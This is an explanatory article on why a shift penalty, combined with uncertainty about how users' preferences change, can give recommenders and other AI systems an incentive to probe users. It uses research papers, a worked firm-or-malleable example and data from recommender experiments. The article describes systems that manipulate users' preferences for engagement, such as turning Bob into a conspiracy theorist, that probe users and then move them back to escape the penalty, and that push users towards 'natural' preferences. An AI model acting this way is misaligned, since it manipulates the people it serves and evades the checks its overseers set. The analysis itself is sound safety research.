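# Uncertainty about how users' preferences change, and the incentive it gives AI systems to experiment on users

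## The penalty, the unknown response and the reason to test it

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees online, can change what that person likes. So can chatbots and other AI systems that people use regularly. One proposed safeguard is a penalty that lowers the system's score when it changes a user's preferences. The size of the penalty depends on how the user responds to the system, which nobody knows exactly. The system may therefore score better if it learns how the user responds, and one way to learn this is to experiment on the user.

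A system can have this incentive without wanting or planning anything. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) informally say that a system has an incentive for any behaviour that would raise its reward in training. They add that a system may never act on an incentive, for example because it lacks the data or capacity.

### One user and one feed

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) compares three effects from psychology using the example of Alice, who dislikes sports but whose feed starts to show them. Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often, so Alice comes to like sports more. Under operant conditioning, clips raise her liking for sports if they are better than she expected and lower it if they are worse. Under hedonic adaptation, any change in her liking fades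 and she returns to her usual level, whatever the feed shows.

Each of these is a hypothesis about Alice's *preference dynamics*, the rule by which her preferences change over time, including in response to what a system shows or says. Even within one hypothesis, the size of the response is unknown. In the mere-exposure model of Curmei and colleagues, each clip moves the user's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards that clip. Suppose Alice's taste for sports starts at −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the clips are at 1. If the fraction is 0.1, ten clips move her taste to 0.48, a shift of 0.98. If it is 0.01, they move it only to −0.36, a shift of 0.14.

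These fractions are invented, but a spread that wide is plausible. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, each extra showing of a fictitious product raised people's rating of its proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points. Other experiments found decreases, with liking for a song falling 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of play.

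A *shift penalty* is a cost in the system's objective for moving a user's preferences away from a chosen *baseline*, which might be her starting preferences or the course they would have taken without the system's steering. To compute the penalty for a feed that Alice has not yet seen, the system needs her preference dynamics. At best it has a *posterior*, the probabilities it gives to the possible dynamics after seeing its data. The obvious remedy is to average:

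$$\text{score}(\text{plan}) = \text{task reward}(\text{plan}) - \lambda \sum_{f} p(f \mid D)\;\text{shift}_f(\text{plan},\, \text{baseline})$$

Here *f* runs over the candidate dynamics, *D* is the data so far and *p*(*f* | *D*) is the posterior. The sum is the *expected penalty*, the shift penalty averaged over the posterior. The *penalty weight* λ sets how much the expected penalty counts against the system's other goals.

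Suppose the system assigns equal probability to Alice being quick (fraction 0.1) or slow (0.01), and measures shifts from her starting taste. The expected penalty for ten sports clips is then 0.56. With a weight of 5, the penalty subtracts 4.9 points if she is quick, 0.7 if she is slow, and 2.8 on average, which is the figure the system uses. If sports clips earn 2 points more, before the penalty, than a feed that leaves her taste alone, they are worth showing only if she is slow. A system that cannot tell whether she is quick or slow will not show them, and if she is slow it forgoes 1.3 points.

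So the answer has a *value of information*, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before it chooses. The system gains from a test because it can choose a different feed depending on the result. The data alone do not lower the expected penalty, since a consistent reasoner expects the probabilities it assigns after a test to equal, on average, the ones it assigns now.

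A system can explore without being given an explicit reward for curiosity. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) sets out the standard mathematics for planning when the dynamics are unknown. The planner keeps a posterior over the dynamics, updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and result, and includes the whole history in the state from which it plans. Its estimate of an action's value therefore takes into account what the action would reveal. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the result as an implicit trade-off between exploration and exploitation. If the unknown dynamics are a person's, the system explores by experimenting on that person.

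### What Alice likes and how her likes would move

Most work on uncertain preferences concerns what a person wants now. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that shares the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. In its office-supplies example, a weight between 0 and 1 represents how much the human values paperclips relative to staples. The robot can make 50 of each or 90 of one kind, so it should specialise only if its estimate of the weight is below 4/9 or above 5/9. The robot therefore gains by learning the weight, although nobody made learning a goal. But the weight is static, so making paperclips doesn't change how much the human likes them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes an objective that the human knows and the robot must infer.

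Robots can also test people to learn such things. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated self-driving car to edge towards a neighbouring lane and see whether the driver there reacts. They contrast *passive learning*, which updates on whatever data arrive, with *active learning*, which chooses actions partly for the data they will produce. The planner's reward is the expected drop in uncertainty about the driver plus a weighted term for ordinary driving aims such as avoiding collisions. In simulation, the active car formed more accurate beliefs about the driver than the passive one in every scenario. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies the same idea to learning a person's current goal, and warns that a robot guided by its own uncertainty may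 spend too long on situations that reveal little.

The car's edging over is a *probe*, an action taken on a user at least partly to learn how the user responds. Sadigh and colleagues explicitly assume that the driver's preferences and driving style stay the same throughout, which makes the probe fairly harmless as far as preferences go. An attentive driver, for example, is still attentive after the car moves.

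Preference dynamics, however, can be observed only when preferences change. A system could know Alice's current taste precisely and still not know whether it changes quickly or slowly. To learn that, the system has to compare her taste before and after she watches some clips, and the difference is the shift that the penalty counts.

### A model in which the system can change the reward

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a formal setting for this. The Markov decision process, the usual model of sequential choice, has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The paper's Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a set of possible reward functions and tracks which one the person holds at each moment. Its transition rule gives the joint probability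 of the next state and the next reward function, based on the current state, the person's current reward function and the system's action. An action can therefore change how the person will judge later actions. The change may be to a belief or a mood as well as to a preference in the narrow sense, because Carroll and colleagues include anything that affects the person's evaluations.

Carroll and colleagues' leading example has one user, Bob, and a system with two actions. It can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates seeing them at +100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment, which Carroll and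 colleagues argue is roughly what recommenders trained on long-run engagement do.

The first exposure subtracts 100 from the total reward and every later one adds 100. Over two steps, influencing Bob yields 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best plan is to convert Bob and keep him converted, although natural Bob would never have agreed to it.

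A shift penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the system's reward for each step that Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, can reverse this. Over three steps, a penalty above 35 removes the incentive to influence him. Over ten steps, the penalty must exceed about 78, and 90 is enough at any length. These figures assume that one exposure is certain to convert Bob. If he were immune, each exposure would lower the system's reward by 100, and the system would leave him alone even without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues assume known dynamics throughout, but acknowledge that in practice a system would have to learn them.

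A ban on influencing people's preferences can rule out useful systems. Carroll and colleagues also examine a ban, in the form of a rule that the person's reward function must evolve exactly as it would if the system did nothing. In most of their examples, the only plan that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. A penalty leaves room for useful systems, but it requires a way to measure influence, and it applies to good and bad changes alike. For example, a penalty on shifts would treat Bob's case the same as another that Carroll and colleagues describe using the same numbers, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman off the couch and she is glad of it once she has energy.

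### Shifts away from what?

The simplest baseline is the set of preferences the user had at the start. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on manipulation, object that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are for the better, as when a news feed keeps a reader informed. As an alternative, they point to "natural shifts", an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system. The DR-MDP paper similarly measures influence against a policy of permanent inaction. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, leave the choice of baseline open. They measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under some baseline policy, which for an educational system might be the conduct of a human tutor.

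Each of these baselines except the starting preferences is itself a prediction from preference dynamics, so both terms in the subtraction are uncertain.

A field experiment on the platform X suggests that a reasonable guess about how users will respond can be badly wrong. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023; 4,965 completed the survey at the end. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, but switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on those attitudes. The likely reason is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they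 keep following after it is switched off.

The effect is small, and party allegiance did not change. Still, someone who tested only switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it has no effect on political attitudes. Using users' attitudes after the switch-off as the "natural" baseline would also have included the algorithm's influence in that baseline. The result supports Kanwal and Tran's conclusion that preference evolution "must be learned rather than assumed".

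### Learning a response means provoking it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) builds a recommender that learns preference dynamics and penalises the shifts it predicts. Carroll and colleagues sketch how a system might learn these dynamics from records of many people over time. Their procedure assumes that people in the same cognitive state change by the same rule, and that the records cover every transition that matters. The second assumption is the difficult one, because records of how fifty sports clips affect someone like Alice exist only if someone like her has been shown fifty sports clips. An attempt to reduce uncertainty about influence can therefore itself influence people. A penalty meant to stop a system from shifting its users' preferences may give it a reason to shift some of them a little, to learn how far it can safely go.

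How much this matters depends on the kind of test, and asking is the mildest. Asking Alice a question reveals something about her present taste, though she may be a poor judge of how fifty clips would affect her. Questions can also change behaviour. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found that asking people what they intend or expect to do has a small effect on what they then do (a standardised difference of 0.24). Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary under the same title, note that their own review had reached a different conclusion, and they see a limited case for using the effect in public health. Whatever its exact size, the effect is small compared with that of weeks of a changed feed.

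The system could go further and vary what the feed contains. It might add one sports clip to the cookery and compare Alice's ratings before and after. On the numbers above, a single clip moves a quick Alice by 0.15 and a slow one by 0.015. If her ratings vary by 0.2 from day to day for unrelated reasons, the system can learn almost nothing from one clip about whether she is quick or slow. After ten clips the two Alices differ by more than 0.8, and the daily variation hardly matters. The system could instead spread small changes over thousands of users and average out the noise, provided that those users respond alike.

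With a single user, or with users who differ, a system usually learns more from a bigger push, and at some point varying the feed becomes deliberately shifting a person's preferences to see where they end up. There is no sharp line between the two, and the same clip can be both a recommendation and a test. The penalty applies to shifts that happen during a test, which discourages the largest ones, but the system still has an incentive to experiment when what it learns improves its objective by more than the test reduces it.

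Testing also assumes that one of the candidates is true. Suppose Alice follows hedonic adaptation, but every candidate in the system's posterior is a version of mere exposure with a different fraction. The system then has a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth, so no amount of data can lead the system to it. Because Alice keeps returning to her old level, each new clip counts as evidence for a very small fraction, and the system grows more confident in a rule she does not follow.

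## A worked example: a user who may be firm or malleable

This made-up example is smaller than Alice's. It has only two kinds of user, and simple arithmetic shows when a penalty gives a system a reason to probe the user.

A user is either firm or malleable, with probability 1/2 each. A personalised feed gives the system a task reward of 10. It shifts a malleable user's preferences by 30 and a firm user's by 0. A neutral feed gives a reward of 0 and shifts nobody's preferences. Before it settles on a feed, the system can run a probe, such as a few days of altered recommendations. The probe gives no reward, reveals the user's type with certainty and shifts a malleable user's preferences by 3.

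At a penalty weight of 1, the personalised feed scores 10 for a firm user and 10 − 30 = −20 for a malleable one, which averages −5. The neutral feed scores 0, so a system that cannot probe picks it. A system that can probe shows the personalised feed if the user turns out to be firm and the neutral feed if not, which scores 5 on average. Probing lowers the score by 3 if the user is malleable, or by 1.5 on average. That leaves 3.5, which is more than 0, so the system probes.

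For any penalty weight λ, the plans score as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{personalise at once:}&\quad 10 - 15\lambda\\
\text{neutral feed:}&\quad 0\\
\text{probe, then personalise only if firm:}&\quad 5 - 1.5\lambda
\end{aligned}
$$

Probing is the best plan when λ is between 10/27 (about 0.37) and 10/3 (about 3.33). Personalising immediately is better than probing below that range, and the neutral feed is better than probing above it.

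| Penalty weight | Personalise at once | Probe first | Neutral feed | Best plan | Expected shift | Expected shift if the system cannot probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 4.7 | 0 | Personalise | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 0 | Probe | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1 | −5 | 3.5 | 0 | Probe | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −35 | 0.5 | 0 | Probe | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −50 | −1 | 0 | Neutral | 0 | 0 |

The system has a reason to probe the user only when the penalty is moderate. At penalty weights below 1/3, it would show the personalised feed even to a user it knew to be malleable, so finding out whether the user is malleable wouldn't change its choice. Between 1/3 and 0.37, finding out could change the choice, but the gain would be smaller than the loss from probing. The net gain from probing peaks at 4, at a weight of 2/3, where the two feeds score the same. Above that weight, the gain from finding out stays at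 5, while the loss from probing rises steadily and eventually exceeds it.

Only the upper limit depends on how common malleable users are. If one user in ten is malleable, it rises from 3.33 to 30, because the probe seldom shifts anyone and usually ends in a personalised feed. If nine in ten are malleable, it falls to 0.37 and no weight makes probing worthwhile. Keeping the system from probing therefore takes a heavier penalty when malleable users are rarer.

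### Many users, and a probe that the system can undo

Suppose that *N* users share the same unknown type and the system probes one of them. If that user is firm, the system can personalise the feed for all *N*. The expected score from probing is now 5*N* − 1.5λ, so the upper limit on the weight λ at which the system still probes rises to about 3.33*N*. With 1,000 users, λ must exceed about 3,333 to deter the probe. At λ = 1, probing raises the expected total score from 0 to 4,998.5.

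Real users differ, so one person's reaction would reveal less about the others than assumed here. But the same multiplication applies to one person over time. If the personalised feed earns 10 a week for a hundred weeks, and a single probe at the start shows whether the user is firm or malleable, the upper limit is about 333.

The upper limit exists only because the penalty counts the shift that the probe causes. Suppose instead that the penalty counts only the distance between where the user starts and where she ends up, and that the system can undo the probe by moving her back. The probe then adds no penalty. At every weight above 1/3, probing first scores 5 and personalising at once scores less, so no weight in that range deters the probe. Malleable users are also likely to be the easiest to move back. If their preferences return to the old level on their own, as under hedonic adaptation,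 the system only has to wait.

### The best case for letting the system probe

At a weight of 0.5, a system that does not probe uses the personalised feed and causes an expected shift of 15, while one that probes causes an expected shift of 1.5. Probing reduces the shift in each malleable user from 30 to 3, and firm users get the same feed either way. Banning probing at this weight, and changing nothing else, would therefore multiply the expected shift by ten. Doctors use the same reasoning when they try a drop of a drug on a patient's skin before giving a full dose.

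A gentler probe could cause more shift overall than the original. Suppose it shifts malleable users by only 1, but the system then misjudges one in five users of each type. The expected shift rises to 3.5, because the system mistakes a fifth of malleable users for firm ones and moves them by 30. The gentler probe would cause less shift than the original only if the system identified users' types correctly more than 93% of the time.

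This defence works only when the alternative to probing is the personalised feed. Once the weight passes 2/3, a system that cannot probe gives everyone the neutral feed, and the ability to probe raises the expected shift from 0 to 1.5. Firm users then get a personalised feed, while malleable users get a shift of 3 and the neutral feed they would have had anyway. How acceptable that is depends largely on whether the task reward of 10 measures the benefit to firm users or advertising revenue, because that determines whether malleable users bear a small harm for the sake of firm users or for the company.

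### Why a free answer cannot lower the system's expected score

The 5 points that the answer is worth, before the cost of the probe, illustrate a general theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are, never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, among them an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In symbols, with *a* for an action, *θ* for the user's type, *e* for the result of the observation and *u* for the score:

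$$\sum_{e} p(e)\,\max_{a}\sum_{\theta} p(\theta\mid e)\,u(a,\theta)\;\;\ge\;\;\max_{a}\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)$$

The right side is the expected value of acting now, when the chooser must pick one action without knowing the truth. The left side is the expected value of waiting for the result and then taking the best action given that result. The left side can never be smaller, because the chooser can still take the same action after every result. At a penalty weight of 1, the right side is the larger of −5 and 0, which is 0, and the left side is half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best whatever the result, as the personalised feed is at weights below 1/3.

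Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied the related question of when one experiment is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. A sufficient condition is that adding random noise to the better experiment's results reproduces those of the worse one. For two hypotheses, such as firm and malleable, Blackwell proved that this condition is also necessary. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* points out that when the condition holds, a chooser who minimises expected loss does at least as well with the better experiment, whatever probabilities she starts from.

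Blackwell's result gives a precise sense in which a system learns more from bigger pushes. Suppose a user's reaction is proportional to the push, and the day-to-day noise in her ratings stays the same. A system that has seen her reaction to a big push can scale it down and add noise to get exactly the kind of data a small push would have produced. The data from the big push are therefore at least as useful for any purpose, and the only drawback of a bigger push is the effect of the push itself.

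### Where a probe breaks the theorem's assumptions

Good's theorem assumes that observing causes no loss, so it doesn't cover a probe that shifts a user. In the example, this is easy to correct for by subtracting the loss, which is 1.5λ. Other assumptions are harder to correct for.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that the observation must not affect any event on which the success of the available actions depends. But a probe works by acting on the user, and the example assumes that a firm user stays firm afterwards and that the personalised feed is still worth 10. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the villain is. The information is free, but it spoils the novel, so it is rational to refuse it. Something similar would happen if a firm user noticed the test and came to distrust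 the feed. If the feed's value with that user fell from 10 to below 3, probing would no longer be worthwhile at a weight of 1.

The theorem also requires the chooser to be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that someone who thinks she might update badly can be right to turn down free, relevant information. Most AI systems only approximate Bayes' rule, so their designers have reason to doubt that the systems will update correctly.

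The claim that free information cannot hurt also assumes exact probabilities. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a chooser who has a set of possible distributions and judges each plan by its worst expected value across the set. Free information still cannot hurt her if she can ignore it, but it can if she has to act on it. A recommender that adjusts automatically to every click may be unable to ignore what it learns.

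Above all, the utility in the theorem is the system's own. Neth notes that the argument does not work when one party decides whether another should learn something, a point Good made in 1974. Suppose the system can estimate each user's type from old records, for free and with 80% accuracy. With its own penalty weight of 1 for shifts, its expected score rises from 0 to 2. For a regulator who uses a weight of 10, the score falls from 0 to −25, because the system now shows the personalised feed to a fifth of malleable users, when it would otherwise have shown it to none of them. So even free and fairly accurate information can make the outcome worse by the standards of someone who cares more about the shift than the system does.

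### Caution and probing in control theory

Engineers faced the same trade-off when they designed automatic controllers for machines and processes they did not fully understand. Feldbaum (1960) introduced the idea of dual control in *Dual control theory. I*. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), Feldbaum observed that such a controller must both steer the process towards its objective and disturb the process to learn how it responds, so that it can steer better later.

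Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with about the simplest system possible:

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + b\,u_k + \text{noise}$$

The controller tries to bring the state *x* to zero by applying a push *u*, without knowing *b*, the response to the push. If *x* were the distance between a user's taste and some target, *b* would be how malleable she is. Let μ be the controller's best estimate of *b*, σ² the variance of that estimate, and *U* a cost on pushing. A "certainty-equivalent" controller acts as if μ were exact, whereas a cautious controller also takes the variance into account and pushes less:

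$$u_{\text{certain}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U+\mu^2}\qquad\qquad u_{\text{cautious}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U+\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

The controller learns more when it pushes harder. If the noise has variance *Q*, the variance that remains after a push of size *u* is σ²*Q*/(*u*²σ² + *Q*). When σ² and *Q* both equal 1, the variance stays at 1 without a push, falls to 0.5 after a push of 1 and falls to 0.1 after a push of 3.

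Caution can therefore prevent learning. A very uncertain controller acts only weakly, even when the state is far from its target, so it learns almost nothing and stays uncertain. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. The system that cannot probe is similarly stuck at a penalty weight of 1. It shows the neutral feed because it does not know the user's type, and it cannot learn the type from the neutral feed.

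The cautious rule is still optimal for a controller that looks only one step ahead, because it has no later decision that information could improve. A controller begins to probe once it plans at least two steps. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, a first push somewhat above or below zero gives the lowest expected loss, so it is better than doing nothing.

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) separated these motives mathematically by approximating the expected future cost as the sum of a deterministic part, a caution term and a probing term. The caution term reflects uncertainty that the present action cannot reduce, though the action can change how much that uncertainty affects the cost. The probing term reflects the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions come up, weighted by roughly how much removing it would help.

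They then simulated seven versions of a two-period problem with an unknown response, and caution outweighed probing in six. In one of those six, a controller that treated its estimate as exact would have made a first push of 2.53, but the best first push was 1.63. The exception was a version in which the best estimate of the response was zero. Four other methods made no push in that version, and their average cost was 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller pushed by 2.40 and reduced the average cost to 18.70, fairly close to the optimum of 17.60.

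Part of the explanation is what Bar-Shalom and Tse call accidental learning. In the other six versions, a controller also learned about the response from the push it made for ordinary reasons. A recommender that already steers its users will likewise learn much of what it needs to know without deliberate tests. Probing is most valuable when the system would otherwise do nothing, as happens under a fairly heavy shift penalty.

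Bar-Shalom and Tse also showed that probing gains a controller nothing when its actions cannot change how uncertain it will be afterwards. If a system needs to learn only what Alice likes now, and her ratings are equally noisy whichever clip it shows her, then no clip is more informative than another. But the system can learn whether her preferences are firm or malleable only when something pushes her.

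The incentive can also arise when a system plans for the worst case instead of averaging over probabilities. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) presents a controller that plans this way. In one simulation, it stays inactive for three steps because exploring isn't yet worthwhile, then randomises its action for a single step and quickly learns the unknown response. Replacing the expected penalty with a worst-case penalty may therefore change the timing of a system's experiments without preventing them.

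These results assume that the designer knows the correct form of the equation and only needs to estimate its unknown numbers. Klenske and Hennig assume that the system responds linearly to a push, that the noise follows a bell curve of known width and, for simplicity, that the response stays the same over time. But a person might well respond less to the tenth push than to the first.

### Making the system's beliefs part of the state

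Planners for unknown dynamics, as the previous section explained, include the whole history in the state. In the firm-or-malleable example, one number summarises that history: *m*, the probability that the user is malleable. It starts at 1/2, and the probe moves it to 0 or 1. If *V*(*m*) is the best score the system can expect from a given belief, then:

$$V(\tfrac12)=\max\left\{\,10-15\lambda,\;\;0,\;\;-1.5\lambda+\tfrac12V(0)+\tfrac12V(1)\right\}$$

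$$V(0)=10,\qquad V(1)=\max\{\,10-30\lambda,\;0\,\}$$

The immediate return on the probe is −1.5λ, which is negative for any positive weight λ. The probe can still be the best action because what the system learns from it helps the system choose well later. A planner that kept *m* fixed at 1/2 throughout its calculation would never probe.

In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) apply this method with a person as the unknown system. Their simulated self-driving car has to estimate, for example, how distracted a nearby driver is or which lane that driver prefers. Its planning accounts for how these estimates may change as well as how the cars may move. Hu and Fisac point out that the optimal plan probes people only as far as this improves the robot's own expected performance.

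Hu and Fisac contrast their method with explicit dual control, in which designers add a term that rewards information and tune its weight by hand. Sadigh and colleagues gave their car such a term, and removing it would remove the stated reason for the car to edge towards other drivers. Hu and Fisac's planner has no such term. Similarly, deleting a curiosity bonus from a recommender with a shift penalty would not change the incentive in the firm-or-malleable example.

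The incentive is narrow, though, because optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. A system at a penalty weight of 1 gains from learning whether a user is malleable, but gains nothing from learning her favourite colour unless that affects the score of some feed. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that even the best plan under uncertainty generally earns less than the best plan for known dynamics, because learning can take extra actions. In the example, a system that already knew each user's type would score 5 on average instead of 3.5.

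Exact planning of this kind is rarely feasible. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, writes that the optimal solution is quite easy to characterise but hard to compute, and engineers have developed many approximations. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* describes a method that reduces computation by simulating many futures without updating beliefs within each one. With unlimited samples, its plans still converge on the optimal ones. A deployed system might therefore act on only part of the incentive, or probe too much or too little.

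### When the system's model is wrong

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes that even a perfect planner of this kind is optimal only relative to its starting beliefs. Suppose nine users in ten are malleable but the system believes that half are. At a weight of 1, it probes and expects to score 3.5 per user. It actually scores 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7, whereas the neutral feed would have scored 0. This kind of error can correct itself, because each probe reveals a user's true type and the system will soon learn how many users are malleable.

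An error about the probe's accuracy is more dangerous. Suppose the odds are back at one half and the system treats its probe as infallible, but the probe is right only 60% of the time. The system again predicts a score of 3.5 per user but actually scores −2.5. The expected shift is 7.5 instead of 1.5, because the system shows the personalised feed to two malleable users in five. A system that used the correct accuracy would not run the probe, since at this weight a probe has to be right at least 77% of the time to be worth running.

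A probe can mislead in several ways. A user who changes slowly would look firm in a short test, and other users may behave differently because they know about the test. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) warns of this second problem when a robot tries to learn what people want, and compares it to a gymnastics coach, who does not demonstrate a move the way she would perform it at the Olympics. A user who suspects that her feed is testing her might similarly hold back, and the system would class her as firm. It would detect the mistake only if it kept measuring her preferences after switching her to the personalised feed.

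## Learning from past records: a recommender penalised for shifting preferences

A system might not need to experiment on users if its operator already has records of how people reacted to earlier feeds. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell took this approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), where they tested a recommender penalised for shifting preferences on simulated users.

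### From records to a penalty

For each step, the records contain the slate (the list of items on offer) and the item the user chose. They do not contain her preferences, which nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume a choice model, a formula that links what a person likes to what she picks:

$$P(x\mid s,u)\;\propto\;P(x\text{ in }s)\;e^{\beta\,u\cdot x}$$

Here *u* is the user's preferences and *x* is an item, each written as a list of numbers, and *u*·*x* is how much she values the item. The factor before the exponential is the item's share of the slate *s*. The number β measures how consistently she picks what she values, and at β = 0 her preferences don't affect her choice.

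A neural network takes a user's slates and choices so far and outputs probabilities over her preferences at the next step. The choice model turns these into probabilities over the items on the next slate, and training adjusts the network to match those probabilities to users' choices. The network learns how preferences change indirectly, without being given a rule for it, because it must track those changes to predict later choices well.

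To forecast the effect of a new policy (a rule for choosing slates), the operator gives the network a user's history and uses the new policy to pick a slate. The operator then draws a choice from the network's predicted probabilities, adds the slate and the choice to the history, and repeats. The forecast is the average over many runs.

The penalty compares this forecast with two baselines, which Carroll and colleagues call "safe shifts". One is the user's starting preferences. The other is her "natural" shift, which here means how her preferences would have moved if a random recommender had picked the slates. The distance from either is:

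$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t\cdot x_t-u^{\text{safe}}_t\cdot x_t\,\right]$$

The distance is how much more the user values the items she chose than she would have valued them with the safe preferences. For example, the distance is large if Bob, a conspiracy theorist, loves videos that he would have hated if he had not become one.

The recommender's objective is engagement minus a weight times each distance, where engagement is the value of the chosen items to the user at the time. In the experiments, the weight on each distance is in effect 1/3, which reduces the objective to the unweighted sum of three scores for the chosen items, based on the user's current, starting and natural preferences.

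### What the penalty changed

The test needed simulated users because true preferences can be observed only in a simulation. The simulation represents each user's preferences, and each type of content, as a direction on a circle. Users start near 130 degrees and drift towards preferences that would be convenient given the feed they expect, an idea adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. How consistently they choose, measured by β, depends on where their preferences lie on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Consistent users engage more, so a recommender gains by moving people towards 270 degrees, although users shown random slates mostly drift the other way.

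Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 records of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training and 2,500 for checking. To test the penalty separately from the learned model, they first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with the exact dynamics:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
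| Plans long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans one step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For the long-term planner, the penalty cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Some rise in the sum was expected, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The size of the trade-off is more informative, with users losing 2.2 points by their current preferences and gaining about 6 by each of the others.

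The "distance" can also be negative. Users of the penalised long-term recommender valued their items at 5.28 but would have valued them at 6.21 with their starting preferences, so the distance was −0.93. The formula gives the system a bonus when its items suit a user's starting preferences better than her current ones. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing rewards gives an example of where this can lead. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. A system that judges its actions by Derek's natural preferences has an incentive to push him into poetry, and so to change those preferences.

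### Where the learned model went wrong

A real operator would have only the records. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained long-term recommenders inside the learned model, then compared the model's estimates with the true scores:

| Recommender | Score | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Estimated | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
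| No penalty | True | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Penalty | Estimated | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |
| Penalty | True | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The penalty still worked when the recommender trained in simulation. Its true score was 15.52, close to the 16.05 of the one trained on the users themselves. The model also ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly. But it gave the unpenalised one more than twice its true score, so an operator who approved any recommender with an estimated score above 7 would have approved it.

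One explanation is that the model errs most when a policy leads to situations unlike those in the records. Every slate the recommender could choose also occurred in the records. But the recorded slates were random, so hardly any recorded user saw the same kind of content many times in a row, as users do when a recommender steers them towards one region.

The separate scores support this only in part. The model estimated the unpenalised recommender's engagement at 6.49, close to the actual 6.40. Most of the error, 3.31 points out of 3.81, is in the score by natural preferences. That score depends on how the same users would have changed under random slates, which the records cover well. But to estimate it, the model has to infer a user's initial preferences from what she did after the recommender began steering her. Carroll and colleagues found that such estimates were somewhat worse than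 ordinary forecasts, and they suggest that both the rough guess about the starting point and the change of policy contribute. The model misjudged how users would have changed naturally, and put the steered users' distance from that course at 5.0 when it was really 8.2.

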